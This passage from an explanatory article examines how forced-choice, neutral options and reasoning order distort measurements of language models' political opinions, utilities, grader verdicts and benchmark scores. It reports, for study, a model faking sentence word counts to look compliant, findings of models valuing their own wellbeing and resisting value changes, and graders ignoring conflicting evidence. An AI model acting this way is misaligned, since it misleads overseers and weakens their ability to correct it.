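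They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral answered every time, and GPT-3.5 answered at least 80.6% of the time. GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. So how often a model picked a side depended on the kind of pressure as well as the amount.

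In a sample of 100 unforced replies that didn't pick an answer, 95 said that the model couldn't express an opinion. Yet 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only six refused to answer. A "no opinion" option would have grouped most of these replies together, including some that clearly favored one side.

In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues forced GPT-3.5 and Mistral to answer ten versions of the question, with small wording changes such as "view" instead of "opinion". Both models always scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but each model's results varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the test's 2020 placements.

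Finally, the two models were asked to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing when choosing from the list to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition.

Most of these changes moved the models to the right economically and toward the libertarian end socially. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so the cause may not be political. A tendency to agree with listed statements, or to argue against a proposition in an essay, could produce the same shift if the propositions happen to be worded so that disagreement counts as a right-wing or libertarian answer. The free-text prompts also required the models to take a side, so they changed how the models answered without allowing neutrality.

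### How testers measure political opinion now

Developers have since turned to tests that don't ask the model for its position. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one that uses realistic, open-ended prompts. Anthropic sends its models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether the replies differ. It also scores how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Axios also quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

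Tests like these measure whether a model treats users evenhandedly, which is what most users have reason to care about. They don't show which side the model would take if it had to choose, because a model could lean strongly to one side and still write equally good essays for both.

Other researchers still use questionnaires, and their results also depend on the method. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The models leaned left, but when they voted on actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the center. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Their votes suggest resistance to change, or a bias toward the word "no", rather than a position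 on the left–right scale.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that wording, language, answer format and elicitation method could all change a model's political position. It recommends reporting both the position and how far it moves. It also warns that setting the randomness to zero can hide variation in a model's answers while making them more sensitive to the prompt.

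*The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the left lean many studies find in models may come from forcing them to choose an answer. The chat model it examined gave balanced replies to all 84 open-ended prompts. But the paper argues that training left a partisan structure intact beneath the balanced text. If so, the model's neutral replies are not good evidence that it has no political leaning.

### Utilities from "A" and "B"

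Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) probably made the most ambitious use of forced choice, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid causing global devastation, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The prompt ended with "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." They presented the options in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

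They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. Each utility has an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To compare $x$ with $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model's chance of preferring $x$ is then $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Equal averages give 50%.

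Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. The largest ones preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in under 1% of the triples tested. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of them, so they can't be the general explanation for the models' choices. The utilities also changed little when the researchers varied the language, the phrasing or the labels. However, none of these checks added a third option, so they show that the answers to a two-way question are stable but don't establish that the question suits every pair.

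Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also found that larger models were more opposed to changes in their values.

To get exchange rates like these, they fitted a curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$ to the utility of $N$ lives in each country and found the numbers at which two curves are equal. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the rate is

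$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

A small slope $a$ makes this exchange rate very large. Suppose $a$ is 0.2, $b_2-b_1$ is 0.46, and the variances in each comparison add up to 1. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but the model chooses the favored country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. It also chooses ten lives over one *in the same country* only 68% of the time. This model has a weak response to numbers more than a strong view about nationality, and the exchange rate alone can't distinguish the two.

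Mazeika and colleagues did consider indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money at \$10,000 and the car at \$1,000. They conclude that models use "always pick A" to express indifference, and they count such pairs as 50–50. In support, they show that the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders.

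Averaging would also help if the model simply had a fixed pull toward "A" that expressed nothing, because it would cancel that pull. In Huang's yes/no tests, a fixed pull toward one reply had the most effect where the model's stance was weakest, and a pull toward "A" could work the same way. The car example doesn't establish indifference either. If the car were worth exactly \$3,000 to the model, it should prefer \$3,100 to the car. But the next amount in the example is \$10,000, so GPT-4o might have had no settled preference anywhere within a range of several thousand dollars.

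### The same comparisons with reasoning

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) is a newer paper that uses small improvements to test whether models' preferences are consistent. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with the same 30 alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer the stronger versions to that alternative.

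Their main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's preference for the outcome never fell from one version to the next stronger one. The table also gives the share with a statistically clear upward trend. In each cell, the first percentage is with reasoning off and the second with reasoning on.

| Model | Never fell | Clear upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3, 58.2 | 86.1, 76.8 |
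| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1, 74.3 | 82.3, 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3, 58.6 | 77.2, 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0, 80.1 | 63.5, 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9, 74.0 | 89.6, 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5, 70.7 | 79.1, 75.8 |

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average, so they didn't misunderstand the versions. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that *Utility Engineering* overstated how coherent models' values are, and that reasoning helps more than model size does.

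The second conclusion needs some care because a model that always picks the outcome, or never does, passes the main test perfectly, since its preference never falls as the outcome improves. Opus 4.6 had the highest score on that test but the lowest share of clear trends, and its average preference hardly changed between the weakest and strongest versions. Reasoning reduced the share of clear trends in all six models, so some of the gain may come from answers becoming more all-or-nothing, rather than following the improvements more closely. The prompt also changed when reasoning was on, which may have contributed to the gain.

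Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning off, the average score was 68% for outcomes about life and species, but only 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. The people who wrote the training text disagree about religion and personal freedom, and a model might have no settled preference on either.

### Stated and acted preferences under different menus

A ranking matters more if it predicts what a model will do. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rankings do this for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, taken from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles.

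To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the model which of two values should take priority when they conflict, presenting every pair in both orders and in five wordings. To measure what the paper calls revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model has to make a decision, for example as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each action the model chose counted as a win for the values that supported it. These revealed preferences are still only text, since the model described a choice without carrying it out.

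In the forced-choice version, the model had to pick one of the two values or actions. The expanded version added "equal" and "depends". Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral replies out when they ranked the values, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings and $n$ is 16. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

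| Stated preferences | Acted preferences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Forced | higher for models generally; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Neutral replies allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama, the increase in correlation means that a value's positions in the two rankings were typically between three and four places apart, down from nearly six. With only 16 values, unrelated rankings could easily have a correlation of 0.2, but very probably not 0.7.

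On the abstract questions, the share of neutral replies ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues think the correlation rose because dropping these replies removed weak preferences and left ones strong enough to carry over to the dilemmas. This explanation is reasonable, since arbitrary answers to those questions in the forced version would have added noise to the ranking.

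Dropping replies can also distort a ranking, because Mahajan and colleagues ranked the stated values by the share of decided comparisons each one won. If a model's only decided comparisons for privacy are against creativity and adaptability, and privacy wins both, then privacy scores 100% and ranks above a value that won eight of ten comparisons against stronger opponents.

The third row doesn't show that stated and acted preferences are unrelated. When neutral replies were available for the dilemmas too, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models used them nearly every time, leaving almost no choices to build a ranking from. A ranking based on so few choices won't correlate reliably with anything. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action. The prompt for these dilemmas also required the reply to start with the letter, so a model without hidden reasoning had to choose "depends"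 or an action before writing anything about the case.

Mahajan and colleagues set the randomness to zero and argue that the stability of the rankings across identical runs shows real tendencies. But an arbitrary answer would be just as stable at that setting. Consistency across the five wordings and two orders is better evidence, since an arbitrary answer is less likely to stay the same when the wording or order changes.

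They also put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking, and consistently moved the Claude models' choices further away. One possible reason is that a single ranking doesn't summarize a model's preferences well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) forced models to compare every pair of items in four collections, including jokes and people to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. It found that a mixture of several rankings predicted the choices better than one.

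### What "depends" leaves out

When asked whether privacy or truthfulness matters more, a model may answer "depends" because it has no settled preference, or because it has a definite preference in every concrete case and the question doesn't specify a case. A sensible person might well say the same. Excluding the reply treats the model as having no preference, when the question may have lacked detail.

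A "neither" option can also draw answers simply because it is offered. People give a larger share of neutral answers when they are offered a middle option. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a version of the small model Phi-3.5 chose "Cannot be determined" for 42.2% of common-sense questions, although every question had an answer.

When a model is forced to choose where there is no preference, an unrelated trait often sways its answer, which is worse than choosing at random. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as a user with a particular attitude to risk and no preference about color. One question offered a bright orange or a muted gray phone case. Changing the user from liking risk to avoiding it should not have affected the choice of color. But across five models, this and similar choices shifted by more than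 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of the test cases. When the prompt stated a definite preference, that share was at most 3.6%.

The models could correctly report that the user had no preference, yet their choices still followed the user's attitude to risk. Where this also happened in prompts that didn't mention color, the choices shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. Random answers would average out over many repetitions, but a consistent association like this one won't, so it can look like a stable preference even though under the instructions there is none.

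Ren and colleagues studied simulated users, and models may behave differently when they answer for themselves. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang found a related problem when models reason about other people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), they gave four models someone's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer when the ranking didn't settle the question. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle contained 20 items, and they seldom said they were making an assumption.

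A neutral option can reduce one model's overconfidence but cause another to abstain too often. Adding "not enough information" as an option helped on some of Hosseini and colleagues' tasks. On one of them, it improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to questions with no determinate answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when the answer was determinate.

### The case for forcing a choice

There is still a good argument for forced choice. Developers train chat models to stay neutral on contested subjects, so a model may say it has no opinions whether or not it leans one way. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a test that directly asks whether abortion should be legal will record such a model as neutral. Removing the neutral option prevents this trained reply. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing people differently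 by country when asked outright, although its choices, taken together, imply that it does.

Models also have to make choices in use. An AI agent with one free appointment and two patients can't answer "depends", and a small leaning would matter across thousands of such cases. *Mind the Gap* offers some support for this argument, since models' forced choices in the dilemmas agreed with the preferences they stated when they could have stayed neutral. Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the item with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

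The argument's weakness is that a model without a leaning also has to answer. A forced choice can reveal a leaning the model was hiding or create one it didn't have, and the answer is "A" in both cases. The persuasion study makes a similar objection to questionnaires, which record a preference even for a model that would have refused to answer a real user. It instead lets the model talk with a simulated user over several turns to see which positions the model defends or gives up.

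Several of the models in *Mind the Gap* chose "equal" or "depends" for most dilemmas, but the models in Huang's free-text test nearly always made a clear decision. So many clear decisions would be surprising if neutral replies always meant that a model had no preference. At least some models seem to choose "depends" because it is offered as an option.

But the two studies used different models, dilemmas and questions, and Huang told the models to decide. A model can answer "neither" to "Which action do you prefer?" but not to "What would you do?", because doing nothing is also a course of action. People who are badly torn still act when they have to, and may say afterward that they could as easily have done the opposite. So a clear decision in free text shows what the model is likely to do, but not that it had a settled preference.

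A better comparison would give the same model the same dilemmas many times in both formats, then slightly improve one of the options. If the model answers "depends" from the menu but makes the same decision every time in free text, and switches only if the other option is made much better, the neutral reply was probably a habit. If its free-text decisions vary from run to run, or change with irrelevant details, "depends" was the more accurate answer.

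### Stated preferences as evidence about model welfare

Some researchers ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and one way to look for them is to ask models what they prefer. Suppose a model does have interests, and its developer wants to know whether it would rather keep or lose access to old conversations. If the model is indifferent, the developer can do either. If it has no settled preference, something may be lost either way. If it is unwilling to say, it might have a strong preference. A forced choice between "A" and "B" produces an answer in all three cases, so the developer can't tell which one applies.

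GPT-4o's apparent preference for its own wellbeing over that of an American comes from many choices between "A" and "B", with no way to reply that the comparison made no sense. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model wants anything for itself. But a model's statement that it has no preferences is weak evidence too, because training can produce that statement whether or not it is true. In Röttger and colleagues' sample, some replies gave the disclaimer and then argued for one side.

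Researchers should therefore include separate replies in welfare tests for "equal", "I can't rank these" and "I'd rather not say", and report how often the model uses each instead of discarding them before the analysis. A forced version of the same question is still useful as a comparison. An apparent preference deserves more weight if it also appears in free text, persists when the labels and order change, and reverses only when the other option becomes noticeably better. Even then, the test would show only that the model has a stable preference. No answer format can show whether satisfying that preference would be good *for* the model.

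## Grading prompts and benchmarks

Researchers often have one language model score another's work, because paying people to read thousands of long answers costs too much. As with any model, the prompt determines whether the grader reasons before it answers, which replies it may give, and whether it can decline to take a side. The grader's answers determine other models' benchmark scores and often guide their training.

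### What a grader does

Some graders compare two answers and pick the better one. Others give a single answer a score, or check it against a rubric, which is a list of requirements for a good answer. With a rubric, the developer usually asks about one requirement at a time, such as whether a medical answer sends the user to a hospital, and the grader replies true or false. Each requirement $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and $z_k$ is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The answer's score is

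$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

Faults have negative weights, so marking one "true" lowers the score. Suppose an answer meets requirements worth 5 and 3 points, misses one worth 2, and has a fault worth −4. It scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. If the grader overlooks the fault, the score doubles to 0.8.

The developer also decides where to put the grader's explanation, or critique. There are three common layouts:

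- critique then verdict, which is reasoning-first
- verdict then critique, which is answer-first
- verdict only.

Developers who use rubrics commonly ask for the critique before the verdict. The experiments on arithmetic and flight routes seem to support this order, since a grader can use its critique only if the verdict comes afterward.

### Better training from verdicts given first

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used graders with each layout to train two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, the model in training wrote eight answers, the grader scored them, and the training favored those that scored higher than the others. The graders were Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the trained models' answers to four sets of medical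 and scientific questions.

Two trained models, two graders and four tests make 16 settings. Verdict then critique scored best or tied for best in 12 of them, compared with three for each of the other layouts. The table shows these counts and each layout's average score out of 100, which the paper doesn't report.

| Layout | 3B grader: average | 3B grader: best or tied | 20B grader: average | 20B grader: best or tied |
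|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique then verdict | 34.1 | 0 of 8 | 35.2 | 3 of 8 |
| Verdict only | 34.9 | 1 of 8 | 35.0 | 2 of 8 |
| Verdict then critique | 35.9 | 8 of 8 | 35.3 | 4 of 8 |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the smaller grader, and much of that comes from two gains of more than four points on the science tests. Several of the smaller grader's other gains are no larger than the variation between training runs.

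Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader writes inaccurate critiques and then bases its verdict on them. For example, if an answer must mention a hospital and the grader wrongly writes that it doesn't, the grader will probably mark that requirement as missed. A grader that gives its verdict first can't be misled by its own critique. This explains why the order mattered for the 3B grader but hardly mattered for the 20B one.

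The explanation doesn't account for the gap between the verdict-then-critique and verdict-only layouts. In both, the grader chooses its verdict before any critique exists, so they should do equally well. Yet with the 3B grader, verdict-then-critique was a point better on average and never worse. Having to justify a verdict may change how the grader processes the answer, or the prompts' wording may explain the difference. The verdict-only prompt told the grader to leave the explanation field empty. The verdict-then-critique prompt asked for a "brief" justification, while the critique-first prompt didn't ask for brevity.

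In a further experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was both the grader and the starting point for training. Putting the verdict before the critique scored higher than the reverse order on three of the four tests, by less than a point each time, but 3.5 points lower on the fourth, so it was slightly worse on average.

### More accurate, or more lenient?

A trained model's score is an indirect measure of its grader, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the verdicts themselves. They took the majority vote of three larger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as the correct label for each requirement. Verdict then critique had the highest accuracy in five of the eight combinations of trained model, grader and subject (two of each). No humans labeled the verdicts, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the larger models, which may share the graders' mistakes.

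Giving the verdict first also made the graders more lenient, so they approved more of what deserved approval and more of what didn't. Leniency can raise accuracy even if judgment doesn't improve. Suppose a grader correctly passes 80% of the requirements that answers meet and correctly fails 70% of those they miss, while a more lenient version correctly passes 90% and correctly fails 60%. If answers meet 70% of the requirements, the lenient version raises overall accuracy from 77% to 81%. If they meet only 30%, it lowers accuracy from 73% to 69%.

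The trained models' test scores were also a poor guide to how well the graders distinguished between answers. A model learns nothing from a group of eight answers that all get the same score, because none is marked as better than the others. When the 3B grader marked medical answers by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened in 12.6% of groups with the verdict first and 7.3% with the critique first, yet the verdict-first grader produced the better model. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-20B gave only verdicts and 38.8% of groups had identical scores, but the trained model scored within half a point of those from the other layouts on the medical tests.

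### Why a matching critique proves little

Zhang and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of replies in which the critique supports the verdict. The auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, counted a "true" as consistent only if the critique supported every part of the requirement, and a "false" if the critique identified at least one missing part. In seven of eight settings, replies were more consistent when the verdict came before the critique, and the researchers count this as better judgment.

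A critique written after the verdict should match it better than one written before it, even if the critique only rationalizes the verdict. If a grader chose "true" or "false" by tossing a coin and then wrote a persuasive case for the result, its critiques would always match its verdicts, but on a set of requirements split evenly between true and false, it would be right only half the time.

When a grader writes its critique before its verdict, a mismatch between them shows anyone checking the output that there is an error. For example, if the grader writes that the answer omits the dosage and then marks the dosage requirement as met, at least one of the two is wrong. Putting the verdict first may remove the visible contradiction without fixing the error. Instead of checking whether the critique agrees with the verdict, a better test would give a second model only the critique and check whether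 it reaches the correct conclusion. That would measure whether the critique contains good evidence.

The remaining two measures have a similar weakness. They reward a grader for giving the same verdict when asked five times and when the instructions become stricter or looser, so a grader that always replied "true" would get full marks on both. Graders that gave only a verdict did best on the first measure, and graders that gave a verdict and then a critique usually did best on the second.

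### Taking the reasoning away

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found evidence in favor of reasoning before judging. Their graders compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question and each pair shown in both orders. The main score is the share of pairs for which the grader changed its judgment of which answer was better when the order was swapped. The six answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

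The graders normally explained their reasoning before choosing. In that setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, and Qwen3-30B on 16.2% and 41.3%. When Feng and colleagues told the graders to give only a verdict, most became less consistent. Qwen3-30B got 52% worse on the hard pairs, while a few of the strongest graders, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved.

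In this study, weaker graders gained the most from reasoning, while in Zhang and colleagues' study the weaker grader did better without it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ. Comparing two long answers takes more steps than checking one requirement, so writing out the comparison can help more. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a grader that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. Across 13 graders, the more consistent ones made fewer errors against known labels (rank correlation 0.89). But that result compares different models, and doesn't show that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

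Reasoning about the question separately from the answers also helped. Inconsistency fell by 16.1% when a grader wrote criteria once per question and applied them to every pair of answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that graders otherwise change their standards from pair to pair.

### Using all of the grader's probabilities

A grader that scores an answer from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score, and most software keeps only the likeliest one. Suppose it gives one answer a 50% chance of a 7, 40% of an 8 and 10% of a 6, and gives another answer 50%, 10% and 40%. Both get a 7. If $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$, the average

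$$\sum_{k=1}^{9}k\,p_k$$

is 7.3 for one answer and 6.7 for the other, so it preserves a slight preference that the single score hides.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the two methods with and without reasoning. The table shows how often three graders, scoring one answer at a time, gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Ties count as half right. Each cell lists the percentage with reasoning first, then the percentage without.

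| Grader | Likeliest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1, 84.0 | 87.4, 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6, 72.2 | 72.7, 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4, 62.7 | 63.8, 72.1 |

Across all the scoring tests that used the average, graders without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores: on the same benchmark, the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. After writing a critique supporting a 7, a grader assigns little probability to 6 or 8, so averaging adds almost nothing.

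In the notation used earlier, a grader that scores without reasoning outputs $p(A\mid Q)$, while one that first writes a critique $R$ outputs $p(A\mid Q,R)$ for that one critique. Averaging over many critiques would restore some of the spread but multiply the compute required. The comparison is therefore between immediate scoring and a single line of reasoning.

The advantage of skipping the reasoning mostly disappeared when the grader had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Reasoning then helped every grader except GPT-4o on one of the two benchmarks. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the other benchmark when it had to choose without reasoning. Wang and colleagues think that comparing answers directly is harder for a small model than scoring them. The graders are old, and a newer reasoning model that reasons privately before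 giving its score may already have narrowed its distribution of scores.

Some companies now sell typed decision models, graders that take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each, without writing any text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared eight of them with conventional graders that explained before choosing. On a set of varied user questions, the typed models picked the better answer 65% to 78% of the time, and the 2026 conventional graders did so 72% to 80% of the time. The conventional graders typically cost 37 times as much, mostly because of the explanations.

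All eight typed models favored an answer for its position. Lukassen and colleagues measured this bias by swapping the two answers, finding how often the verdict flipped, and subtracting the noise floor. The bias was 8 points for a model called Jev and 24 for the worst of the eight, but at most 6 for the 2026 conventional graders.

The typed models give no explanation, but they also differ from the conventional graders in their training and in how they receive the question. Two of them were made from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as a conventional grader. A false claim that most people preferred the other answer changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond the noise floor, compared with 26% and 27% for the two typed models. The conversion made them easier to sway, but the design can't isolate which part of it was responsible. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the position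 effect, whatever its cause, but doubles the price.

### Verdicts that graders are allowed to give but avoid

A grader may take a side even when it is allowed not to. In fact-checking, a grader judges a claim against evidence and may be allowed to answer "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" instead of "supported" or "refuted". Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, counted how often graders answered "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label was one of the other two.

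One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. According to the evidence, they don't in healthy people, but there is a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim as conflicting, but a panel of three graders called it refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then tested four more recent graders, one at a time, on 150 claims labeled conflicting and 35 labeled as having too little evidence. For the results in the last column, the grader first listed the evidence for and against the claim.

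| Grader | Took a side: conflicting | Took a side: too little evidence | Took a side: conflicting, after listing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 38.7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 24.7% |

These rates came from a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. It included a description of when to use the label, an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to "refuted", and three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". With neutral wording that only named the four options, the graders took a side on 59.3% to 64.4% of the conflicting claims. Listing the option therefore had much less effect than giving instructions about when to choose it.

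The graders may have overlooked the conflict, or seen it and taken a side anyway. To find out, Xu showed each grader the same evidence in a new session and asked only whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims they had judged correctly with one-sided evidence, these two models reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two graders failed a preset check on the method, so their results are inconclusive.

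This resembles the snowballing experiments of 2023, in which GPT-4 rejected its own false claims when asked about them separately. But asking about conflict also prompts the model to look for it, so the graders may not have noticed the conflict when they chose a verdict. The version with listed evidence avoids this problem because the graders wrote down the evidence before the verdict. When GPT-5.6 Terra took a side in that version, its list contained opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's did in 23 of 33. Listing the evidence first reduced the error for three of the four graders, but graders still often disregarded evidence they had just listed.

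A tester also can't detect the discarded option from the probability of the verdict. In a check on gpt-oss-120b, using a prompt that asked for reasoning first, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. Xu concludes that the model had already made its choice in the reasoning and was only copying it into the verdict field.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. A careful person might, for example, call the claim about masks refuted and mention the exception. The dataset's creators reported reasonable agreement between annotators overall (a kappa of 0.619), but not for the "conflicting" label, and nobody has independently checked the cases that Xu used. The recognition results are more convincing than the raw rates because they compare a grader with itself.

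Combining graders' votes can hide the minority view. In 13 of the panel's 27 errors on conflicting claims, two graders outvoted a third that had picked neither side.

### Why guessing pays

Benchmarks can discourage "don't know" even when a model is free to say it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a "don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

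In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep presenting guesses as facts partly because benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "don't know", including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "don't know" below an answer with invented facts. Several of the ten also used model graders, which sometimes mark confident wrong answers as correct and so further reward guessing.

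The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)c$$

which is above zero only when $p>c/(1+c)$. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and setting the penalty to

$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Substituting this into $c/(1+c)$ gives $t$, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds $t$. When $t=0$, there is no penalty, and the scoring rule is the usual one.

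For $t=0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives 2, which is a mistake, because a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds. For a model that is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it is −0.2 points, and at 75% it is zero.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses at them and gets four right.

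| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the prompt, as some human exams do, so that a model can adjust its caution. They also want the rule in the main benchmarks rather than separate hallucination tests, which developers can ignore while competing on accuracy.

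The rule works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% sure but right 60% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question at this threshold. The right level of confidence also depends on the format. On Yu and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was well above this threshold when it reasoned first and far below it when it answered first. If those averages applied to every puzzle, the model should attempt them all when it reasons first and decline them all when it answers first.

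Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Xu suggests that the incentive to guess could also be why graders avoid inconclusive verdicts. But that tendency would have to carry over from other tests, since "conflicting evidence" earns full credit in fact-checking when it is the right label.

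## Questions asked to oversee AI systems

A grader that avoids inconclusive verdicts makes a benchmark less accurate. The same tendency does more harm when the question is whether an AI agent has just broken a rule, because someone may act on the answer. Developers ask models to report on their own conduct, ask other models whether a message or an action is acceptable, and ask people to check the results. Researchers have tested the form of some of these questions directly, but for others the best guide is evidence from the same form of question in other settings.

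### Asking a model what it did

An overseer might simply ask a model, "Did you break a rule? Answer yes or no." A model biased toward the word "no", like several that Huang tested, would look innocent whatever it had done. The question also doesn't specify a rule, so an honest "no" may mean only that the model didn't notice the problem.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an open report that avoids both problems. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or difficult judgment calls. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports. A separate reward model scored each report only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task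 therefore kept any reward it got by cheating, and could get more by admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right. In its report, it marked that instruction as not followed.

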